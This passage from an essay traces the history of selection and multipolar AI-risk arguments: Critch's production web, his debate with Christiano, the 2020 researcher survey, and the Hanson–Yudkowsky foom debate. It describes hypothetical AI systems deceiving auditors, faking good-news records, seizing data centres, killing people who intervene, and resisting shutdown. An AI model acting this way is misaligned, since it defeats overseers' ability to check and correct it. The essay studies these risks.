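Critch and Krueger's conclusion does not depend on repeated selection. Farmers replaced horses with tractors even though tractors do not reproduce, and automated companies could similarly replace human ones in a single round. The human fragility argument then explains why people would die. Type 2b implies that the surviving companies will be able to operate without people, but not that they will become more selfish, more deceptive or more eager to grow.

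A retention premise would strengthen the weakest part of the argument. If successful companies copied their rules into new subsidiaries, those that reinvested everything would spread, as a closed loop of firms might in Alexander's scenario. This would explain why the economy stops serving people. People would also be less likely to escape through voluntary protection, because the protectors would keep losing ground, though Critch and Krueger make neither point.

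Parts of a selection argument appear elsewhere in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger discuss systems whose developers fail to recognise that they are prepotent, and warn that a selection process might favour systems that hide dangerous abilities. This is close to Christiano's point about tests that reward systems for seeming harmless, and both points could apply within one laboratory.

Critch and Krueger discuss "purpose inheritance", a research direction about AI systems that create other AI systems. An AI system has a "heritable purpose" if its descendants' actions, taken together, serve the same purpose as its own. They wanted human survival to be such a purpose. They considered whether a good goal would last from one generation to the next, but not whether descendants that dropped it would outgrow those that kept it.

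The last of the 29 directions comes closest to evolution, since it concerns populations in which competition does not destroy or replace the humans. In its example, Alice writes a blog to attract clients to her small business. Her competitors hire specialists in search-engine rankings, so she hires one to do her layout, then to choose her headlines, and finally to write the posts. She resembles Bostrom's outsourcing upload, but she stays in business throughout and changes her own behaviour under pressure, which belongs to the second term of the Price equation. It would have been selection if she had refused and lost her clients to bloggers who outsourced.

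Type 2b is therefore a forerunner of the later selection arguments. It lacks one of their premises, though a reader who knew those arguments could add it in a sentence. Critch returned to the automated economy in 2021 with his production web scenario, and Krueger co-authored the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

It is harder to tell how much type 2b owes to earlier writers. Critch and Krueger credit the claim that a machine economy could become unstoppable to Alan Turing's 1951 text *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. In the passage they quote, machines that never die sharpen their wits by talking to one another and eventually take control. Turing imagines many machines there, but he doesn't mention companies, trade or selection.

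Critch and Krueger cite Hanson's *The Age of Em* in a list of debates they chose to omit. They mention his economy of emulations "modified and selected for performing valuable work" only to ask whether humanity would be extinct if emulations survived and biological humans did not. They leave the question open because they doubt the answer would much affect present research. They also exclude futures in which people survive but do not flourish, so their analysis leaves out much of what worried Bostrom about evolution.

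Even so, Critch knew people who had made the earlier arguments. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Bostrom and Christiano, among others, for uninterrupted conversations of at least three hours each about existential risk from AI. He therefore probably knew their views, but this does not show that type 2b came from them.

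## Critch's production web and the dispute with Christiano, 2021

Critch and Krueger had described type 2b as a short chain of steps. On 31 March 2021, Critch turned it into a set of stories in a forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In each story, humanity dies out because of AI technology, although no single person or machine is the cause. In the comments, Christiano asked why people would lose anything if every machine served its owner, and the two argued at length.

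### The production web

In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants", programs that analyze a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly. It eventually replaces some chief executives, and companies that hold back from using it fall behind.

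The most automated companies negotiate faster, and they begin to trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Robotic factories that can build almost anything join them. Together they form the production web, which can run without input from outside companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

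Each company now roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its true objective is a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the boom. People have little reason to complain at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Prosecutors cannot show that consumers are worse off, which is the test for harm under antitrust law. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

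By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary for daily life to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not, until nobody can survive.

Critch then retold the story with different agents taking the steps.

| Version | Whose work the software takes over first | What banks and governments do |
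|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers, then engineers | Companies stop using banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| 1b | Engineers, then managers | The same as in 1a |
| 1c | Managers, then engineers | Banks automate themselves, and governments demand detailed reports |

Every version ends the same way because each moves toward more automation and less human control. The order in which the two jobs are automated does not matter, as long as both eventually are.

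Version 1c also explains how automated companies would prevail over governments, which type 2b did not. In this version, governments ask the companies to explain how their spending benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose importance, as in Bostrom's argument about rival countries. Some citizens want the production web shut down, but their governments could do it only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

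### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch called the common cause a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, meaning a process that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different moments. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than keeping one member away from the restaurant.

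Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained it using the structure of a market. Whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators, may explain a disaster better than the decisions of any one firm.

According to Critch, a process like this is robust because a control loop corrects departures from its course. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. A company that keeps its human managers loses business until it automates or closes, and either outcome raises the share of companies with automated management.

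Critch's argument applied whether automated rivals replaced the banks or the banks automated themselves. Only replacement counts as selection. A RAAP can involve either kind of change, so the concept is broader than a selection argument.

Critch proposed two kinds of remedy and thought both were probably necessary. One was to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other was to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he said researchers still had to work out what that level was.

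A reader who admired the post objected that Critch assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that replaces its staff. The reader thought more detailed stories could answer most of these objections. Even so, slow adoption would weaken the control loop and give governments more time to act before they depended on the production web.

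### The fast stories

In the "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the war that follows kills everyone. Having people in the loop does not prevent the war if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. The robust process here is deterring threats with threats. Selection plays no part, because nothing in the scenario multiplies or inherits traits.

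Version 1d is a production web that forms within about a year. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to create decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which trade by themselves in a digital currency. The DAOs win people over with free houses and favourable news. By the second year, three of them are covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

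Critch thought such factories more likely in a world with many powers because of "competitive pressures selecting for agents (companies, DAOs, etc.) that produce things more quickly". This is the clearest statement of selection in the post. Critch identifies a population, an advantage and the resulting trait, but does not say whether a fast producer's successors will also be fast. Copying the software would make that likely. In Critch's story, however, when one of the three DAOs begins to expand faster than the others, they agree to divide the planet between them, which suspends the competition that would have favoured the fastest.

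That agreement also poses a problem for Critch's wider argument. Machines that can divide a planet peacefully could presumably strike bargains on behalf of human owners too, and whether they did so would depend on their goals.

### Christiano's question about aligned firms

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the assistants and DAOs in the stories were not doing what their own users wanted. If so, the production web is the familiar problem of a single misaligned system, repeated in many companies. Christiano had the same impression. He pointed out that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the web and produce about as efficiently as possible. So competition can explain why firms produce and invest so much, but not what happens to the proceeds.

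Christiano therefore asked Critch to describe the decision by which an aligned firm acts against its shareholders. The machines in the story still build factories and supply electricity, so if they served people, they could put the same effort into securing food and oxygen. An aligned chief executive could also tell the board where things were heading. Alexander had faced a similar difficulty with his ascended economy.

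Critch replied that the board would already have given up such meetings. In his account, the automated executive at first checks in regularly, and the directors correct it. Then the directors decide that the checks slow the company down and tell the executive to carry on without them, even though it may warn that its decisions will suit them less well. All the boards wish the others would stop, but none manages to arrange it.

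In an invented example with two companies, the figures show how much value one company produces for its own shareholders.

| This company's choice | If the rival keeps its checks | If the rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep checks | 10 | 5 |
| Drop checks | 12 | 7 |

A company gets 2 more by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore drop them and end up with 7 instead of 10, even though neither executive has disobeyed its board.

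Christiano did not accept that such an executive was aligned. He considered it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want, or when it would keep their property for itself unless they checked on it every day. In the example, the last figure is only 7 because the executives serve shareholders worse when nobody is checking. If they served shareholders equally well either way, both companies could drop the checks, work faster and produce at least 10.

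Another commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much work a check takes. If a small team can finish one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition deserves much of the blame when boards stop checking. If each check takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 to the power of a million is practically zero. This arithmetic applies only if small losses multiply and nobody repairs them. Critch mentioned that nearly aligned systems might correct themselves, but he doubted that being roughly right would be enough for this to happen. Christiano was also willing to talk about degrees, but he still thought the machines in the story were far from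 aligned, because they did not take actions they knew would be much better for their owners.

A commenter gave Christiano a different answer, questioning whether firms serve their shareholders even now. Firms try to raise the value of their shares, which is a different goal. Someone may own shares in a company whose factory poisons them, or in two companies, one of which gains a little by destroying the other. An AI system could therefore do exactly what a company asks and still harm the company's owners. This explains the missing decision better than Critch's own reply, because it requires no gradual loss of alignment. But people already live with such companies and rely on governments to restrain them.

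Shulman argued that aligned AI would make governments better at that job. Their advisers would warn them that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders. By his figures, the combined economies of the United States, its main allies and China were worth over $54 trillion, and their lead in AI and computing was even greater. They were few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries catch up with the great powers before anyone could stop them.

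A commenter answered with a version of the flash war in which the AI systems mean well but are bad at military bargaining. They sincerely advise their governments to make automatic threats, and the governments wrongly trust this advice because the systems are good at so much else. Shulman replied that a system powerful enough that anyone would give it control of nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast the danger.

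Christiano agreed that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining, and the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues later pointed the same way.

### How much it costs to look after people

Critch stated his central claim more plainly in the comments than in the post. He wrote that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to win out over entities that value other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. This is a selection argument about the goals of the entities that survive, as well as how fast they produce.

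Christiano thought the advantage was far too small to matter. He cited Shulman, whose Eudaimonians could keep almost all their growth while planning happy lives for later. Suppose that the average person or firm reinvests 99% of its income, and one that looks after people reinvests only 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the caring one's share would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the fall is only 31%.

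| Fraction of income reinvested | Growth while the economy grows 10,000-fold | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700-fold | 17% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |

Keeping people safe and comfortable might take a small fraction of such an income. Christiano added that taxes usually transfer much more than this from savers to spenders. Low-tax countries might slowly gain a larger share of wealth, but a war could redistribute far more in the meantime. He therefore thought such competition was most likely to cause harm through a race to claim space or a war between blocs that saved at different rates, and that people should be thinking about treaties to prevent these.

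Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He gave an example of two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business develops within A. It makes A more productive, until A threatens B and B allows a similar subculture. Each step is too small to alarm anyone into negotiating. The technology works as the subculture's members intend throughout, but they do not care whether humanity survives.

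Christiano asked why people who want power would outcompete people who want human flourishing and invest just as much. Critch answered that the second group would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the power-seeking subculture or investing in it. This supplies the retention premise that type 2b lacked. By the end of the exchange, Critch's argument therefore met all three of Lewontin's conditions: business cultures differ, the ones that win are copied, and the copies keep their priorities. Its population, though, consisted mainly of cultures and the processes inside companies.

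Christiano asked what had made the subculture better at gaining influence in the first place, since copying can only spread an existing advantage. Critch cited Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily than groups with mixed ones. If so, the parts of each culture devoted to production would cooperate with one another better than the cultures as a whole could.

Christiano tested this on a hypothetical market for widgets. An American widget firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money to firms that sold theirs, so competition would favour firms that bargained hard. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two firms that wanted only to enrich their human owners would make the same deal, so the deal gives no advantage to firms that want production for its own sake. Critch said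 he would try to sort out the confusions in a new post.

The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether systems that look after people lose enough ground to be overtaken by systems that do not. In terms of the Price equation, the question is how large the covariance is between indifference to people and success. If looking after people costs a few percent of income, people can stay rich for a very long time even while their share shrinks. If it means deciding slowly when speed determines who controls factories and armies, the disadvantage could be decisive within a few years. Christiano gave figures for the first case, while Critch gave a plausible story for the second but did not estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

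The competitive disadvantage of insisting on aligned systems depends partly on how hard it is to align a single system. The disadvantage almost disappears if developers can build systems that serve people and work just as fast, but if nobody can align the fastest systems, every firm that insists on aligned ones has to use slower ones.

### Christiano's companion story

Christiano had written his own failure story a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* appeared on 7 April 2021. "Outer" refers to a gap between what training rewards and what people want.

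Machine learning systems run factories, design the next systems and manage investments, and soon people can judge them only by results. Early failures are embarrassing. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent earnings. In a war game, drones make sure that messages from a city will still look cheerful, then let the enemy take it.

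When a failure comes to light, developers penalise it and add more cameras, audits and checks on the auditors. The systems learn to plan for outcomes that will still look good months later. People are healthier and happier than before. Many are also frightened, but a country that stopped would lose its military standing unless China stopped too.

Eventually only AI systems understand the sensors, the regulations and the defences. They then seize the data centres, permanently replace the records with pictures of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The instruments show perfect results even though people are dead or powerless.

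Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, and Christiano answered that all of them were. Each one looks for outcomes that people will later judge to be good, whether or not they are. In Christiano's story, therefore, the bad outcome comes from what the individual systems aim for, rather than from how aligned systems interact. Competition makes people adopt the systems quickly, but training on measured results gives them their goal, as in Part I of *What failure looks like*.

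One reader asked why a security system would not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that it could, if people could understand its evidence. The story assumes they can't, which he named as one of the main ways it is more pessimistic than what he expected. He also assumed that alignment would be harder, and that society would handle AI more competently, than he thought likely. A reader who later reviewed the story wrote that it and Critch's post helped make up for a shortage of scenarios about anything other than a single misaligned research project.

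### What each side concluded about alignment research

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, found the two stories very similar and thought both described a plausible way to fail. In his view, each story required failures of both coordination and alignment, and fixing either problem would make it implausible. He acknowledged that Critch's could be read as a coordination failure and Christiano's as an alignment failure. He guessed that one more technical researcher would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought this difference mattered less than which topic the researcher found more interesting. Critch emphatically agreed that interest mattered more.

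Christiano concluded that aligning individual AI systems would be enough to prevent the production web, though not every danger from AI. That December he told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that he expected alignment failures to make the future 10% or 20% worse. That figure accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to total if alignment failed completely.

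Critch thought that large technology companies already had good reasons to make their systems do what they wanted, so a new researcher would add more by helping companies and countries bargain. He said he was not asking Christiano to give up alignment. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would race to abandon control of AI until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over. Shulman replied that aligning individual systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk in either case.

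Christiano objected to Critch's advice on the grounds that the companies in the production web are also trying to make their systems do what they want, and they fail. Critch answered that companies will deploy a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, which may be well before a world full of such systems would be safe. That is a good reason to work on coordination, but it also means that better alignment methods would still help.

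### The predecessors Critch named

Critch did not present the production web as a new idea. His post lists earlier work that explained risks from AI by structure rather than by any one agent's goals:

- Armstrong and colleagues, on AI companies that lower their safety standards in a race.
- Alexander, who coined the term "ascended economy", and Turchin and Denkenberger, who described such an economy as created by market forces.
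- Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements.
- Zwetsloot and Dafoe, on "structural risk".
- Type 2b in ARCHES.

Critch listed Alexander's essay on Moloch separately because its connection to AI was less direct, but he mentioned that the production web had reminded several of his peers of it. A commenter added examples from the existing literature, citing Sotala (2018) and Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), including a gradual transfer of power to a group of AIs that trade with one another.

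The post doesn't mention Hanson or Bostrom, although it uses Bostrom's word "singleton" in passing. Critch must have known of their work, since ARCHES cites Hanson's book and thanks Bostrom for long conversations. Alexander is also an indirect link, since he developed the ascended economy in a review of Hanson's book and quoted Bostrom's description of an empty society in his essay on Moloch.

However, a work's place on the list does not prove that it influenced Critch. He added a short essay by Katja Grace only after a commenter suggested it. Another reader noticed that his self-copying factories resembled those in Philip K. Dick's 1955 story *Autofac*. Critch had never read the story, so he had evidently thought of that part of the scenario independently, and he added a mention of it to the post.

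In the exchange with Christiano, Critch predicted that for at least another three to five years, researchers concerned with existential risk would neglect what happens when many people delegate to many AI systems.

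## How much standing these scenarios had before 2022

Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers would continue to neglect worlds with many people and many AI systems, but he was describing what they worked on rather than what they believed. Scenarios with many AI systems were a minority of published work. In an August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, however, no scenario had majority support, and respondents considered a takeover by a single machine no more likely than several alternatives.

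### What researchers believed in 2020

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Critch's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and 75 (56%) replied. The survey asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

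The last column of the table is not from the survey. It compares each scenario with the definition of a selection argument.

| Scenario | What happens | Does selection play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Many AIs learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically | Yes, beginning in training |
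| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Many AIs pursue easily measured goals, and people lose some influence over the future | Only where cautious countries fall behind |
| War | Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe | No |

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other scenarios", because some respondents gave very high figures. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a figure of 70% or more.

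The typical respondent thought influence-seeking by many systems was about as likely to cause a catastrophe as a takeover by one system. The median estimates for these scenarios differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, which means little with 75 respondents. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, two of which involve many systems.

These figures assume that an AI catastrophe occurs, so they are not forecasts that the events will happen. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that the same survey respondents gave a median probability of about 10% for an AI catastrophe of any kind. Multiplying the two medians suggests a probability of roughly 1% for each scenario, but this is only a rough guide, since the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.

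Respondents can also disagree strongly even when the medians are similar. For the "Superintelligence" scenario, a quarter of respondents answered 5% or less and a quarter answered 20% or more. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to each of at least three scenarios. Alexander noticed that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried somewhat more about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. But Clarke and colleagues found only weak correlations between answers on different scenarios, so respondents did not divide neatly by whether they feared one machine or many.

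The result for Part II is also weaker evidence about respondents' views on selection than it seems. Clarke and colleagues described that scenario to respondents as one in which developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence. Someone could find this outcome plausible because training often goes wrong, without believing that influence-seekers would spread through an economy by outcompeting other systems.

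### A falling estimate for the single takeover

Two years before ChatGPT, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This looks like a large movement away from the single-system argument, though Clarke and colleagues suggested that respondents might just have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

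For example, a hypothetical researcher in 2015 knows of two scenarios, and assigns a 75% probability to a single takeover and 25% to an AI-related war. By 2020 she has read Christiano and assigns his two scenarios 40% between them. If she still thinks a single takeover is three times as likely as a war, her estimate for it falls from 75% to 45%, even though she has found nothing wrong with the argument.

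The 69% figure also depends on respondents' memories of their earlier views, and respondents entered the field in different years. It is good evidence that opinion had shifted before the survey, but it doesn't show when. Some of those who lowered their estimates may have shifted their concern to war or misuse.

Clarke and colleagues gave further reasons to be cautious about their survey results. They said they would do many things differently in a second survey, and they offered the results as one piece of evidence among many. The scenarios overlap, and respondents were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6.

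Another limit came out in the comments under the survey. The researchers had told respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This was a sensible rule, but people may be more willing to spend an hour on a scenario they already find credible, which would make the medians for the less familiar scenarios too high. Everyone in the sample also worked on AI safety or governance, so the results don't show what machine learning researchers in general thought, let alone the public.

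### What researchers wrote about

Clarke and colleagues pointed out that the literature did not match these beliefs. The "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents did not think it more likely. Almost all the others had become salient only "in the last four years or so" (since about 2017, counting back from June 2021). Most of the writing about them was on blogs, and was less detailed than a book and less rigorous than a journal article. Most of the "other scenarios" that some respondents described had no public write-up.

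"Salient" is the right word, because Hanson's article on uploads was already 27 years old by then and Bostrom's survey of catastrophes was 19. The options in Clarke and colleagues' survey show how little standing either had. They chose the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, which did not include Hanson's economy of copied minds or Bostrom's evolution towards a world without consciousness. Critch and Krueger's type 2b was also missing, but it was only a few months old, although Krueger commented on the survey project. A respondent who feared any of these scenarios would have had to choose "other scenarios" or fit the fear under one of Christiano's.

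Clarke and colleagues named the first option, the single takeover, after *Superintelligence* because they thought it was the scenario most people remembered. The book also contains a chapter on multipolar worlds, and they admitted in a footnote that the name was probably a mistake.

A rough count also suggests that the topic had a small burst of attention before ChatGPT. The page for multipolar scenarios on the discussion site LessWrong lists 27 posts, and only 6 date from before 2022. One is the 2015 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, and the other five appeared between April 2020 and March 2021. The list is far from complete, since it omits Christiano's second failure story of April 2021, so the exact numbers don't matter much.

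### The debate over whether one project would pull ahead

The single-takeover scenario had an early advantage because its supporters expected competition to end quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Dai and Crowley write in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument in person in 2011 and that Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. "Foom" is the debaters' word for a sudden leap in the ability of an AI that improves itself.

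In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's claim that an AI able to redesign its own mind would have an enormous advantage. In Hanson's summary of the claim, a cheap machine in somebody's basement might improve itself unnoticed over a weekend and become powerful enough to take over the world.

Hanson replied by looking at how earlier innovations came about. Most software improves through many small advances by many teams, who copy a lot from one another. If the first human-level AI developed the same way, he wrote in *How Different AGI Software*, no team or firm would be very far ahead of the others. A local foom would require "lumpy" innovation, Hanson's term for an advance far larger and more general than usual, by a small team that shared little.

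How much a lead matters depends on how fast everyone is moving. In the invented figures below, two projects follow the same exponential growth path, one 30 days behind the other.

| Time for a project's ability to double | Leader's ability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 times |
| 30 days | 2 times |
| 1 week | about 20 times |
| 1 day | about a billion times |

At the slowest of these speeds, the leader has to compete, trade and worry about being overtaken, while at the fastest the rival hardly matters. But these figures hold only if the rival learns nothing from the leader. If leaks and copying cut the lead to three days, a leader whose ability doubled every week would be only about 35% ahead. Hanson's point about sharing therefore matters as much as the speed of progress.

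A selection argument about rival AI systems hardly applies if one project has a fast takeoff. In the earlier example, corner-cutting agents needed ten rounds of copying to rise from half the population to 86%. If one system takes over during the first round, the outcome depends on its goals, so it makes sense to study those goals rather than the market. Someone who expected a fast takeoff in 2008 could therefore ignore the economy Hanson described without disagreeing with his economic reasoning.

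### Yudkowsky's agreement about competition

Although Yudkowsky set the selection argument aside, he accepted much of it. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), he wrote that if many agents could attack one another and nobody enforced property rights, they would spend huge resources on defence and race to "burn the cosmic commons", a phrase from Hanson's 1998 paper. He thought the vast majority would degenerate into replicators that lived only to seize more resources. He found that future abhorrent and could not understand why Hanson recoiled from a singleton instead.

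For Yudkowsky this was a reason to build a single AI with good goals. His backup plan, in case no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, was that uploads could set up a shared "operating system" with a constitution and majority control to stop their descendants from competing without limit. Six years later Alexander reached a similar conclusion with his "Gardener". Two of the best-known writers on the single-system side believed that unrestrained competition would end badly, so the small amount of writing about selection is poor evidence that people had rejected selection arguments.

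Hanson's reply in the comments mainly concerned how such a plan would affect everyone else. If AI projects announced that their machines would take over the world, he wrote, they could provoke serious conflict, especially if a takeover was impossible. He added that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions. Another commenter feared that a tyrant would eventually capture any singleton, and preferred rival powers even if that meant many casualties. Someone else countered that people who are unsure of their moral views should favour a singleton, because it can dissolve itself later, whereas nobody can call back replicators that have left for the stars.

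One commenter doubted that such replicators would evolve much. Filling the reachable universe takes few generations, because the number of colonies doubles with each one. With 10^22 stars as a round figure, 73 doublings would be enough. That is probably too few for a complicated new trait to evolve, but an existing trait would have time to spread. At the corner-cutters' advantage of 1.2 per round, 73 rounds would turn equal numbers into a ratio of about 600,000 to 1.

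Another reader suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky could both be right if they were describing different periods. Ems might compete for a long time without any group dominating, until a superintelligence appeared and ended the competition. Selection would then help determine who built the superintelligence and what they wanted from it. Neither man discussed this possibility much in the exchange, though it would have connected their arguments.

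### Hanson's complaint, 2017 and 2022

Hanson returned to the subject in August 2017 with *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, when work on AI risk had become what he called "something of an industry". He wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI at that time, yet he found almost no recent discussion of how likely it was. One objection, from the discussion around *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, was that Christiano considered alignment research urgent even though he did not think foom highly likely.

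By 23 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Hanson felt he was no longer part of the conversation about AI risk, and wrote that no one in it had engaged with him for years. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he observed that the machine learning systems of the time were fairly similar in ability and improving gradually. He regretted that so many people who cared about the long-term future still used a sudden takeover as their default scenario. He was also puzzled that many experts rejected Yudkowsky's extreme version of that scenario yet thought AI risk terribly important.

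The survey offers an answer to that puzzle, since many of those experts had other catastrophes in mind, some of which nobody had written up. Hanson was a participant with a grievance, and his impression of what counted as the default is weaker evidence than 75 questionnaire replies. Still, Hanson was a founder of the selection argument about AI, and he thought in mid-2022 that the field had stopped listening to him. That is evidence against any claim that his version of the argument was steadily gaining support.

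### Research on competition that left out inheritance

Other researchers studied competition before 2022, and their research counts as multipolar work. Most of them studied how rivals behave under pressure, and few considered which rivals, or which of their habits, would become more common.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team decides how much to spend on safety, and a team that spends less is more likely to finish first. Adding teams, making them more hostile to each other, or giving them better information about one another can raise the danger. Better information can do this because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. The race has many competitors but only one winner, whose AI then determines what happens. No team leaves successors, so changes cannot accumulate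 over generations.

Researchers studying the politics of AI also took up the subject. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the habit of dividing risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a "structural" perspective, which looks at the incentives around everyone involved. Where the causes are structural, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

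Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent view this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains worked exactly as their builders intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI might have a comparable effect if it helped states find one another's hidden missiles. A government that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would then have a reason to escalate early, even if it wanted only to defend itself and no AI system took part in the fighting.

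What looks like a technical accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the pressures on them also had to change.

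The engineers changed their own behaviour, so the case belongs to the second term of the Price equation. It would have become selection if companies that disabled the brakes had won more business and others had copied their designs, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't extend the case that way. They shared with Critch the idea that replacing one agent may leave the outcome unchanged, and a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats one idea in this discussion as essentially the same as Critch's RAAP. Their article is therefore closer to the production web than to Hanson's ems.

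Work on bargaining between AI systems was growing at the same time. In April 2020 Jesse Clifton published a post on LessWrong about "equilibrium and prior selection problems" in multipolar deployment. Selection here means choosing an equilibrium or a prior, not natural selection. In an equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and many games have several equilibria. Suppose that two AI systems have to divide $100, each serving its own country faithfully. One country trains its system to insist on an equal split, and the other trains its system to insist on a split by population, which would give it $70. Either rule would work if both systems followed it, but with different rules they demand $120 in total and may end up with nothing.

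In December 2020 Dafoe and co-authors, several of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They proposed a research programme on the abilities that help agents cooperate, such as understanding one another, communicating and making credible commitments. This was an attempt to build better participants for a multipolar world. In a selection argument, it would also matter whether cooperative systems can compete successfully with systems that exploit them.

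### "Intelligence or Evolution?"

*Intelligence or Evolution?*, a short post from October 2021, put the selection arguments together. It contrasts two explanations of how the future might turn out, either that someone wanted it that way or that selective forces favoured it. To keep the two distinct, the post limits the second to outcomes that nobody was trying to produce. It places Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Alexander's essay on Moloch, Critch's RAAPs, and ARCHES on the side of evolution, and Bostrom's expectation of a singleton on the side of intelligence. It does not mention Bostrom's essay on human evolution.

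The grouping shows that at least one reader saw these texts as a single line of thought a year before ChatGPT. But the category is looser than Lewontin's, because it also includes markets, game theory and competitive pressure of any kind. The author was highly uncertain which explanation would prove better, and thanked Critch and Dafoe for conversations where the question came up.

The case for intelligence was that people who want something and plan for it very often get it. The case for evolution was that it explains much of the past and present, including which creatures and ideas are common. But evolution will go on mattering only if no single system races ahead of all the others, and if there is some limit to the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from single cells to animals and from tribes to civilisations. The author wrote the post for an impromptu blogging day and did not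 try to settle whether either condition would hold. In the modest discussion that followed, one reader called the post really good and wondered why it had not received more attention.

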